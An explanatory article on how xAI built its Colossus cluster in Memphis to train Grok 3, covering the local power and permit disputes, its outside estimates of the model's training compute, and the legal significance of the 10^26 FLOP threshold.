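# Grok 3 and its pretraining on xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis

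## What was Grok 3, and how was the cluster that trained it built?

Grok 3 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, released it in February 2025. The company trained it on Colossus, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, that began with about 100,000 Nvidia chips and soon grew to about 200,000. xAI's launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), put the training compute at ten times that of earlier leading models. The company has published little else about the run. The DeepLearning.AI article *Grok 3 Scales Up* noted at the time that xAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, size, training data or training methods. Outsiders know about the run mostly from remarks by Musk and his engineers, company announcements, and the filings of SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026.

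A model like Grok 3 gets most of its knowledge in pretraining. The training software splits huge quantities of text into short pieces, called tokens, and has the model predict each token from those before it. The software then compares the prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to reduce the error. For Grok 3, a reinforcement learning stage followed, in which the model attempts problems and the software adjusts the parameters to make correct answers more likely. This also teaches the model to reason at length before answering. The stage produced Grok 3 (Think), which takes seconds to minutes to reply, while plain Grok 3 answers at once.

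Training a model comes down to multiplying and adding numbers. Each such operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The H100, the Nvidia chip used in the first phase of Colossus, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. One chip reserved for one hour is a GPU-hour, so an H100 can perform at most 989 trillion × 3,600, or about 3.6×10^18, FLOP per GPU-hour. Real runs fall well short of that because chips sit idle while data moves between them. The share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic is called utilization. R&D World reported around 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3, which is a measure of chip time rather than the amount of computation.

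### Why xAI built its own site

xAI had trouble running far fewer chips when it trained Grok 2, Grok 3's predecessor. In Business Today's account of the launch event, an engineer recalled that the team could barely get 8,000 chips running at a time because of cooling and power problems. Musk put the number at more like 6,500 effective chips, at 80 percent efficiency. The account is a dramatised retelling, not a transcript, so its wording deserves little weight, but the numbers are roughly consistent, since 80 percent of 8,000 is 6,400.

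xAI wanted 100,000 chips in one place for Grok 3. Musk said at the launch that data centre operators had quoted 18 to 24 months, and he thought waiting that long would guarantee losing to competitors who had a head start. The quote is plausible, since SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the share prospectus it filed in June 2026, gives about two years as the industry benchmark for bringing a new 100-megawatt data centre online. xAI was more constrained by time than by money, and the quickest way to save time was to start with an existing building.

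### From factory to cluster

The building was an abandoned Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis, according to a viewer's notes on the launch video by Junge, in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*. xAI reused the shell and had to add nearly everything that makes a data centre: power, cooling, racks and network. (The company's later marketing has Colossus "built from the ground up", which is true of the computer but not of the walls.)

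On 22 July 2024, Musk announced on X that training had begun on 100,000 liquid-cooled H100s. Six weeks later he announced that the 100,000-chip cluster had come online after 122 days of work and would double in size within months (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). If those 122 days ended at the start of September, work began in early May and training started about 80 days later. The two announcements are consistent only if the cluster Musk described in July was not yet fully online. Nvidia has said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived on the floor.

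xAI said at the launch event that the expansion to 200,000 GPUs took another 92 days. Together, the phases took 214 days, or about seven months.

### Making 100,000 chips work as one machine

Chips have to be connected and coordinated before they can train one model together. During pretraining, groups of chips hold copies of the model, and each group processes its own slice of the data. The next step can't start until the groups have exchanged and combined the corrections they calculated, which gives every copy the same parameters. A step therefore takes as long as its slowest part, and one bad cable can leave thousands of chips idle. R&D World's report on the launch lists firmware and cable faults among the problems the team had to find.

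The technology site ServeTheHome, which toured the building in October 2024, reported that each server holds eight H100s, each rack holds eight servers, and eight racks form an array of 512 chips with its own network switches. At that size, 100,000 chips make about 195 arrays.

Packing chips this tightly keeps the cables short but concentrates the heat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 64 chips in one rack can alone give off about 45 kilowatts, which is hard to remove with air. xAI instead pumps liquid through plates that sit directly on the chips, which allows denser racks, according to SpaceX's prospectus. According to Junge's notes, this took extensive plumbing and specialised engineering.

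The servers in Colossus exchange data over Ethernet, the family of standards that also links office computers. Supercomputer builders had often preferred InfiniBand, a network designed for such machines, because when thousands of chips transmit at the same moment over ordinary Ethernet, large flows land on the same link and queue. Colossus uses Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment, which spreads traffic over many paths and slows senders down before queues form. In October 2024, Nvidia, which sells the equipment, claimed that the network sustained 95 percent of its theoretical data throughput, against about 60 percent for standard Ethernet. That figure measures the network and not the utilization of the chips, which xAI has never published.

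Working in lockstep also makes the site's power demand uneven. The chips compute together and then pause together to exchange data, so demand can jump or drop by many megawatts in a fraction of a second, faster than a gas generator can follow. xAI installed Megapacks, container-sized batteries from Musk's car company Tesla, which charge and discharge to smooth the load.

### Grid power, gas turbines and the permit dispute

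The first phase, with 100,000 chips, needed roughly 120 to 140 megawatts, judging by two later statements. According to Junge's notes, xAI's planned next cluster would have 1.2 gigawatts, about five times the capacity at the time. That implies 240 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and everything else. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives more than 300 megawatts for over 220,000 chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts each.

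The Memphis grid could not deliver that in 2024. The city's utility supplied the site with about 50 megawatts that autumn, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power producer behind it, did not approve a request for 150 megawatts until November. If all 100,000 chips were running by then, more than half of their electricity must have come from generators on the site. This is inferred from capacity because nobody has published metered shares. It is consistent with R&D World's report of temporary generators and with the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, which counted more than 30 temporary gas turbines at the site.

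Accounts of the turbines' role differ partly because they describe different years. In July 2025, the broadcaster WREG reported that the Greater Memphis Chamber had described the 15 permanent turbines, which had just received a permit, as "secondary emergency power backups". SpaceX's prospectus similarly says that Colossus buys grid power as available and uses its own generation and batteries when the utility curtails supply. "Backup" may well be a fair description of the period after the grid connection grew, but it is a poor one of late 2024. The permanent turbines are also large for emergency equipment. Particle News gives their permitted capacity as 247 megawatts, which would power most of the site.

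The dispute was about air pollution in a part of the city that already had a lot of it. xAI had run the temporary turbines without an air permit, relying on an exemption for equipment that stays less than a year. On 2 July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for the 15 permanent turbines with equipment to cut nitrogen oxides. Two weeks later the civil rights organisation NAACP (2025) and the Memphis group Young, Gifted & Green appealed, objecting to the permit and to how the department had handled the unpermitted turbines. The county's air pollution board ended the appeal on 15 December 2025 by a vote of 6 to 1.

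The dispute has since moved a few miles south, to the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power xAI's newer site, Colossus 2. These turbines were not used to train Grok 3. Regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines in Southaven by July 2026, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The NAACP sued over them in April, and the Justice Department moved to intervene on xAI's side. The court refused to dismiss the case on 30 October 2026, according to the environmental law group Earthjustice.

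### Which chips did the pretraining?

Colossus had 200,000 chips on the day Grok 3 launched, but that number is very probably wrong for the pretraining. Many reports use it for the model's training anyway. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, for example, gives the processing infrastructure as 200,000 H100s.

The dates are the main reason to think Grok 3 was pretrained on 100,000 GPUs rather than 200,000. Pretraining finished in early January 2025, according to Teslarati's report on the launch event. When Musk announced that it was complete, Tom's Hardware reported that the run had used 100,000 H100s and that the cluster would expand to 200,000 "in the coming months" for the next model. Six weeks after pretraining ended, xAI wrote in its launch post that it was still "preparing to train even larger models on our 200,000 GPU cluster".

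xAI has not said when the 92 days it reports for the second phase began. If they began as soon as the first phase was complete, the second 100,000 chips were in place by early December 2024, about a month before pretraining ended, and xAI could have added some of them to the run. No source reports that it did, and the timing reported by Tom's Hardware makes it less likely. xAI probably pretrained Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100s, possibly with a small number added late.

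The later reinforcement learning stage probably did use chips from the expansion, though xAI hasn't said how many. In the same post, xAI wrote that it was advancing Grok 3's reasoning "using our expanded Colossus supercluster" and that the models were still in training.

The added chips included H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s but more memory. Musk announced in September 2024 that the doubled cluster would have 50,000 of them. If xAI kept to that plan, they made up half of the expansion. GB200s, from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation, came later.

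| Date | Chips in Colossus | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | Musk's announcement, reported by Hetzner |
| February 2025 | 200,000: about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | Total from xAI's launch event; split from Musk's 2024 plan |
| July 2025 | 230,000, including 30,000 GB200s | Musk's post on X |
| May 2026 | Over 220,000 H100s, H200s and GB200s | Company announcement of the Anthropic agreement |

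### Colossus since Grok 3

xAI began work on a successor almost immediately. It bought a warehouse elsewhere in Memphis on 7 March 2025, less than three weeks after the launch post, and by late August had cooling there for roughly 200 megawatts, by the count of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. This is Colossus 2, where SpaceX is training Grok 5. The original site became Colossus 1.

Colossus 1 now mostly serves Anthropic, a competitor that develops the Claude models. The merged company announced on 6 May 2026, in SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), that Anthropic would get access to the cluster. Anthropic said that the agreement covers all of the site's computing capacity and that it intended this capacity for Claude's paying subscribers. That suggests the chips mainly run finished models for users, although neither company has ruled out training.

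The price appeared two weeks later in SpaceX's first prospectus, as quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity ramped up. The 35 months at the full rate come to about $44 billion, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The fee also covers capacity at Colossus 2, so dividing it by Colossus 1's chip count would overstate the revenue from those chips. SpaceX credited such agreements, including one with Google, with most of the rise in its AI revenue to $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026).

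SpaceX rented out the cluster because of technical trouble, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The company had tried to link the site with two other campuses more than 10 miles away, but it met delays in the connection and also had to deal with an ageing network and a mix of chip generations. Distance and mixed chips both slow synchronized training, because the whole system runs only as fast as its slowest link or chip. The report isn't evidence that the Grok 3 run had these problems, since on the evidence above that run used a single building and, as far as anyone outside xAI can tell, a single type of chip.

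## How much compute did the pretraining use?

xAI has not published a total in FLOP for Grok 3, so every total is an outsider's estimate built from the company's remarks about chips, hours and earlier models. The best known is 4.64×10^26 FLOP, from *Compute-intensive models*, a database table kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models. Other outside estimates are close to 3×10^26. For the pretraining alone, the evidence fits the lower number better, though it doesn't rule out the higher one.

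### What xAI has said

In January 2025, Musk wrote on X that Grok 3's pretraining was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. This is the clearest statement on the subject because he named both the stage of training and the model he was comparing it with, while most of xAI's later statements omit at least one of these.

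At the launch event in February, the multiple became a range, and reports disagree about what it measured. According to Junge's notes, Grok 3 used 10 to 15 times the compute of the previous generation, while Teslarati reported that its pretraining used over ten times as much as Grok 2's. *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3* (Buntz, 2025) instead reported that Colossus was ten times more powerful than xAI's previous supercomputer, and that Musk thought 15 might be closer. A cluster's power doesn't determine the compute used in training, because a smaller cluster can do the same amount of training by running for longer.

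xAI's launch post says Grok 3 was trained with 10x the compute of earlier leading models, but it does not name those models or say whether the figure includes the reinforcement learning stage. If xAI meant models between GPT-4 (about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate) and Llama 3.1 (3.8×10^25 FLOP, according to Meta), ten times that would be about 2.1×10^26 to 3.8×10^26 FLOP.

The 200 million GPU-hour figure also dates from the launch. Neowin's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok 3 reasoning model* reported that over 100,000 H100s provided those hours, and that the total was ten times what Grok 2 had used. Smartprix's *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours* attributed the figure to xAI. Buntz wrote only that Grok 3 "reportedly" used that much, and credited the accompanying list of other models' GPU-hours to Wikipedia. None of these reports establishes whether the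 number covers pretraining alone. It could, since 200 million GPU-hours on 100,000 chips is 2,000 hours, or 83 days, and counting back from early January gives a start in mid-October 2024. If the number also includes reinforcement learning, pretraining used fewer GPU-hours.

### From chip time to FLOP

Converting chip time into compute takes one multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

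Only the utilization is a real guess. Nvidia reported 41 to 42 percent for Nemotron-4 340B, which it trained on up to 6,144 H100s, according to *Compute-intensive models*. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. Buntz lists about 31 million GPU-hours for that run, and 3.8×10^25 FLOP in that time comes to 34 percent of peak. Colossus had six times as many chips to synchronize as Meta's cluster, so 40 percent is a reasonable but not cautious assumption for Grok 3.

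At that utilization, the arithmetic for one day is:

100,000 × 86,400 × 989×10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.4×10^24 FLOP

Reaching Epoch AI's figure of 4.64×10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 136 days. If the cluster was complete at the start of September and pretraining ended in early January, xAI had about 125 days with all 100,000 chips, enough for 4.3×10^26 FLOP. Reaching Epoch AI's figure in that time would have required an average utilization of 43 percent, including any time lost to faults. An earlier start on part of the cluster would have lowered the required average. Musk said in July that training had begun, but he didn't say which model was being trained.

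The GPU-hours suggest a total below 4.64×10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, 200 million GPU-hours yield about 2.8×10^26 FLOP, and at Llama 3.1's 34 percent they yield about 2.5×10^26. Reaching 4.64×10^26 would take 65 percent utilization, far above that of either of the other two runs.

xAI could have reached 4.64×10^26 operations in the same GPU-hours if it did most of the run in 8-bit arithmetic, which uses coarser numbers than 16-bit and runs about twice as fast on an H100. The run would then have needed about 33 percent of the GPUs' 8-bit peak speed. xAI hasn't said which precision it used.

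### How Epoch AI reached its figure

*Compute-intensive models* bases its estimate for Grok 3 on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on xAI's statements that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 used around 15 times more than Grok 2. The table puts Grok 2 at 2.96×10^25 FLOP, and its estimate for Grok 3 is 15.7 times that.

The Grok 2 estimate does not independently support the Grok 3 estimate because, according to its entry, it comes from xAI's comparisons of Grok 2 with GPT-4 and Grok 3. The two estimates depend on each other, and the outside evidence for them is the hardware calculation for Grok 3 and the comparison of Grok 2 with GPT-4.

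GPT-4 is a poor baseline because OpenAI never disclosed its training compute, and the table's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25, a factor of more than five. If the ratios between the three models stay fixed, that interval puts Grok 3 between 1.8×10^26 and 9.7×10^26. The hardware rules out the top of that range, because 100,000 H100s would have needed 91 percent utilization for 125 days to reach it. The hardware is much weaker evidence against the bottom, because the chips could have run for fewer days or at lower efficiency.

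In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI nevertheless labels both Grok estimates "high-precision" and the GPT-4 estimate "low-precision". The "high-precision" label is defensible relative to the many models in the list whose compute Epoch AI had to infer from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Grok 3 estimate at least rests on a known number of chips and a rough training timeline, but it isn't precise enough for the second digit of 4.64 to mean much.

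### Ten times Grok 2, or fifteen?

Most outside estimators who arrive at a figure near 3×10^26 FLOP start, like Epoch AI, with about 3×10^25 for Grok 2, slightly above GPT-4, but multiply it by 10 instead of 15. They then check the result against the hardware. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s would take about 88 days to perform 3×10^26 FLOP, which is believable for a run that had to finish by early January on a cluster completed in September.

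The GPU-hours support this reading. If Grok 3's 200 million GPU-hours were ten times Grok 2's, as Neowin reported, Grok 2 took 20 million. At 40 percent utilization, that is 2.8×10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.96×10^25. So the disagreement is almost entirely about how many times more compute Grok 3 used than Grok 2.

Musk's figure of 15 times may compare numbers of chips rather than training compute. Business Today reported that he recalled 6,500 effective chips for Grok 2, and 100,000 divided by 6,500 is 15.4. The match could be a coincidence, but a chip comparison would explain why Musk's figure differed from an engineer's, and it fits Buntz's report that the multiple described the supercomputer. If so, using 15 as the ratio of training compute assumes that both runs lasted equally long and ran equally well, which nobody outside xAI knows.

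Musk has also given a higher chip count for Grok 2. TweakTown's *Elon Musk says training next-gen Grok 3 will require 100,000 NVIDIA H100* reported him saying that Grok 2 took around 20,000 H100s, which would mean Grok 3 used only 5 times as many chips. Perhaps xAI had or planned to use 20,000 chips but could keep only 8,000 running together. Neither count is enough to determine Grok 2's compute. At 40 percent utilization, 8,000 chips would produce 2.96×10^25 FLOP in about 108 days and 20,000 chips would in about 43 days, and either duration is possible.

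### Testing the estimate against Grok 2's weights

In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2's weights, the trained values of its parameters, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported. Anyone can therefore count Grok 2's parameters, which isn't possible for Grok 3.

Training compute is approximately 6 × active parameters × tokens. For each token, the model uses every active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, which is 2 FLOP per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the same as Meta's stated total.

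Only some of Grok 2's parameters are active for any one token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains eight alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only two of them. In *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, the Hugging Face user kimjohn added up the layers and found 269.5 billion parameters in total, of which about 115 billion are active for any one token. The layer sizes that xAI released with the weights give the same totals. At two bytes each, 269.5 billion parameters take up roughly 540 GB, which is close to the approximately 500 GB that xAI's *Grok 2* page gives for the files.

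With 115 billion active parameters, Epoch AI's 2.96×10^25 FLOP implies this many training tokens:

2.96×10^25 ÷ (6 × 115×10^9) ≈ 43 trillion

That is nearly three times what Meta used for Llama 3.1, which came out the same summer. It is high but not impossible, because developers can train a model on the same text more than once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 according to second-hand reports. Some of the compute may also have gone into images, later training stages, or the part of processing long documents that the formula leaves out.

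If Grok 2 instead saw as many tokens as Llama 3.1, it would have used only 1.1×10^25 FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's central estimate of 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4. But xAI has said that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4. Either xAI was wrong about GPT-4, GPT-4 used less compute than Epoch AI thinks, or Grok 2 had a lot more data than Llama 3.1. Grok 2 would have needed about 30 trillion tokens to match Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

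Another complication is that Musk called the released model Grok 2.5. If it differs from the Grok 2 he meant when he said "10X", its parameter count may not apply to that comparison.

| Basis | Grok 3 compute (FLOP) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 × Grok 2, if Grok 2 saw 15.6 trillion tokens | 1.1–1.6×10^26 | Arithmetic from the released weights and xAI's multiples |
| 200 million GPU-hours at 40% utilization | 2.8×10^26 | Arithmetic from launch reports |
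| 10 × Epoch AI's Grok 2 | 3.0×10^26 | Musk's multiple applied to an outside estimate |
| 100,000 H100s for 125 days at 40% utilization | 4.3×10^26 | Arithmetic from announced dates |
| 15 × Epoch AI's Grok 2 | 4.4×10^26 | Musk's higher multiple applied to an outside estimate |
| Epoch AI's entry for Grok 3 | 4.64×10^26 | Outside estimate |

The lowest estimate, 1.1×10^26 FLOP, is hard to reconcile with the hardware. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s would have done that much computation in about a month, and 200 million GPU-hours would have produced it at only 15 percent utilization. The estimates above 4×10^26 require either the multiple of 15 or a cluster that did almost nothing but pretrain Grok 3 from the day it was complete. An estimate of about 3×10^26 requires neither and agrees with the one multiple that Musk applied specifically to pretraining, so it is the better estimate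 for that stage, with Epoch AI's figure as a plausible upper end.

### Three trillion parameters and the missing weights

In November 2025, Musk told the investor Ron Baron that Grok 3 and its successor, Grok 4, were both based on a model with 3 trillion parameters, about 11 times as many as Grok 2. That figure is the total, but the compute formula uses the number of active parameters, which xAI hasn't published.

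If Grok 3 activates the same share of its parameters as Grok 2, about 43 percent, then it has 1.3 trillion active parameters, and 2.8×10^26 FLOP implies 37 trillion training tokens while 4.64×10^26 implies 60 trillion. If only one parameter in eight is active, the same totals imply about 127 trillion and 206 trillion tokens, which would be an extraordinary amount of data for 2024. The parameter count is therefore compatible with both compute estimates.

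Grok 3's weights would reveal what share of its parameters is active. When Musk released Grok 2's weights in August 2025, he said that Grok 3's would follow in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he answered "Yes" on X when asked whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available. About a year after the original promise, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, described the model as still unreleased. That is a weak source, but there is no sign of a release since. Even with the weights, outsiders would still not know the number of training tokens, which can't be determined from a trained model.

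### Cost and energy

No one has published the cost or electricity use of the Grok 3 run, but Epoch AI has estimated both for Grok 4, which xAI trained at the same site. It estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million.

Epoch AI based its electricity estimate on the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts. It multiplied this by 2.03 to include the servers and network around the chips, and by 1.2 for cooling and losses in power conversion. It then took three quarters of the result, almost 1.3 kilowatts per chip, because chips in training rarely draw their maximum. To estimate the cost, it assumed a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour, which gave $490 million. A separate calculation, which added the cost of wear on purchased chips to the power bill, gave the same figure.

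Scaling those totals down to 200 million GPU-hours gives about 250 gigawatt-hours and $400 million for Grok 3. Over 2,000 hours, that electricity use averages 126 megawatts, in line with what the first phase of Colossus needed. The scaling is partly circular because Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate on what it knew about Grok 3. Epoch AI also cautions that xAI's public statements are often vague.

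If Grok 3 took 4.64×10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, it would have needed about 326 million GPU-hours and roughly 410 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost about $650 million. That is more than Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4, even though Epoch AI puts Grok 4's compute slightly higher, at 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's cost and compute estimates for Grok 4 are consistent only if the chips averaged 57 percent of their 16-bit peak, or if xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work. At that faster rate, 4.64×10^26 FLOP would have cost about $455 million. All of these cost estimates cover only the hardware time and power for the training itself. They are well below what xAI spent on Colossus because they include only a few months' use of chips that the company kept using afterwards.

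## Was Grok 3 the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and why did that matter?

Grok 3 almost certainly took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. It is less certain that it was the first, because Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro twelve days earlier and didn't disclose its training compute. The threshold mattered mainly because governments had written it into law.

The claim that Grok 3 was first comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and means that it was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. The dataset covers only publicly announced models that are notable, for instance because they are state of the art, highly cited or widely used. Many announced models also lack compute figures. Epoch AI had them for only 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023. It thinks the largest models usually become public, so it is unlikely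 that an earlier model of this size has stayed secret permanently. But a company could still have finished a run of this size before xAI and released the model later.

### How firm is the crossing?

The best evidence that Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP comes from the hardware. At full 16-bit speed, 200 million GPU-hours on H100s would yield 7.1×10^26 FLOP, so an average utilization of 14 percent is enough to reach 10^26. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large distributed runs. Even if the 200 million hours include reinforcement learning, pretraining alone could have reached 10^26 FLOP with 70 million of them at 40 percent utilization.

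The GPU-hours figure comes from launch coverage and could be wrong, but the dates also support a total above 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster would pass that threshold in 29 days, and roughly 125 were available.

xAI's comparisons with earlier models are weaker evidence. Ten times the central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1×10^26 FLOP, but ten times the low end of the range in *Compute-intensive models* is 8.2×10^25, which falls short. Ten times Grok 2 also falls short if Grok 2 saw fewer than about 14.5 trillion tokens, slightly less than Llama 3.1 did. Someone who knew only the multiples couldn't be sure that Grok 3 had crossed. It is the GPU-hours that make such low totals hard to believe.

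The low end of Epoch AI's own error range is also above 10^26 FLOP, but only just, at about 1.5×10^26. *Compute-intensive models* marks the Grok 3 entry "Confident", which Epoch AI defines as a 90 percent interval of a factor of 3 either way. That label is arguably generous. The guide gives unreported arithmetic precision as one reason to downgrade an estimate to "Likely", which means a factor of 10, and xAI has published neither the precision nor the length of the run. A factor of 10 would put the low end at 4.6×10^25, below the threshold, but that range is generic, and the number of chips and the dates narrow it considerably.

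### Could another model have got there first?

Three other models released in the first half of 2025 could plausibly have passed 10^26 FLOP. The estimates and labels below are from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (Google) | 5 February 2025 | None | Speculative |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | High-precision |
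| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | Speculative |

Gemini 2.0 Pro is the only other candidate that came out before Grok 3. Some outside analysts estimate from Google's hardware that Gemini 2.0's training used 6×10^26 to 9×10^26 FLOP, which would be more than Grok 3's. In December 2024 Google announced clusters of 100,000 TPU v6e chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. One such cluster can perform about 3×10^26 FLOP in a few months, so two or three together would give the analysts' range. But this is an estimate of what Google could have done. Nobody outside the company knows how many chips the run used, and the compute may have gone into a larger model that Google didn't release.

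GPT-4.5 came out ten days after Grok 3, though it could have finished training first. Its low compute figure comes from a method that Epoch AI uses when a developer has published too little for a direct calculation. Epoch collects benchmark scores for models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks.

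Epoch AI tested this method by holding out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for the largest Llama 3 model was 2.6×10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8×10^25, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true value.

An error of a factor of 2.2 could put GPT-4.5 anywhere from 2.9×10^25 to 1.4×10^26 FLOP, so the estimate can't establish whether it exceeded 10^26. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the largest model in the test used only 3.8×10^25 FLOP. And because the method actually measures capability, it overestimates the compute of models trained with better techniques, which is why Epoch AI declined to apply it to the newer Gemini 2.0 Pro. It likewise underestimates the compute of a model that disappoints for its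 size, as many people thought GPT-4.5 did.

Other evidence also suggests that GPT-4.5 was larger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as a rough figure for GPT-4.5's pretraining. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, that buys 1.4×10^26 FLOP. In a footnote, Epoch AI says it expects the cost was higher, only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. On the same assumptions, 6.4×10^25 FLOP would have cost about $90 million, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

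Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, also said that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than any single OpenAI cluster could provide and that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2.1×10^26 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 was more likely than not above 10^26 as well.

Claude Opus 4 came out too late to be the first model released above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate of its training compute is little more than a guess. The note in Epoch AI's list gives a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 FLOP, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

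### Why 10^26 is a legal line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, set a reporting threshold for AI models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The threshold would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about a fifth of that amount, so the threshold was set for models that nobody had yet released. Section 4.2 told the department to require reports from companies that were training such models or planning to. The reports had to cover the training, the security around it, who held the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make the model do harm.

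The order also required companies to report the location and size of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. The first phase of Colossus had 100,000 H100s, which peak at 9.9×10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, one percent below the threshold, and at about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. The order didn't specify a precision, so the first phase probably qualified, and the doubled cluster qualified at either precision.

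The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of developers in 2024 and that September proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within weeks of the end of Grok 3's pretraining. If that run began in mid-October, it would have passed 10^26 FLOP around mid-November at 40 percent utilization. So the order was in force when xAI planned the run and when the run crossed the threshold, but not when xAI released the model. No report by xAI is publicly known, but xAI may have filed one, because companies sent these reports only to the government.

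The executive order was revoked, but California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same threshold and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes pretraining and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after pretraining. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Grok 3 came out too early to need a transparency report, but a company that has trained a model with this much compute counts as a frontier developer under the law.

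New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have capabilities that could pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above this threshold, including Grok 2, so crossing 10^26 did not change xAI's obligations in Europe. Since Grok 3 was on the market before these duties began in August 2025, xAI has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

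All of these rules depend on training compute, which the developer knows but outsiders have to estimate. This matters little for Grok 3, because every plausible estimate based on its hardware is above 10^26 FLOP. For a model like GPT-4.5, outsiders can't tell from the published evidence whether it would meet the definition.

### The projection and the current record

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It first projected the size of the largest run from trends in spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that other models would be spread below that run much as they had been since 2010. The 2027 figure ranged from about 10 if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms. Epoch AI concluded that regulators who use a fixed threshold would soon have to deal with many models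 or raise the threshold.

The public tally is far behind that. The mid-2025 list had two models with figures above 10^26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes four, with less than a month to go. The true number could be higher, since many developers publish nothing from which to estimate compute. But the count of known models may be one too high, because Epoch AI counts models built on the same pretraining run as one, and Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a 3-trillion-parameter base.

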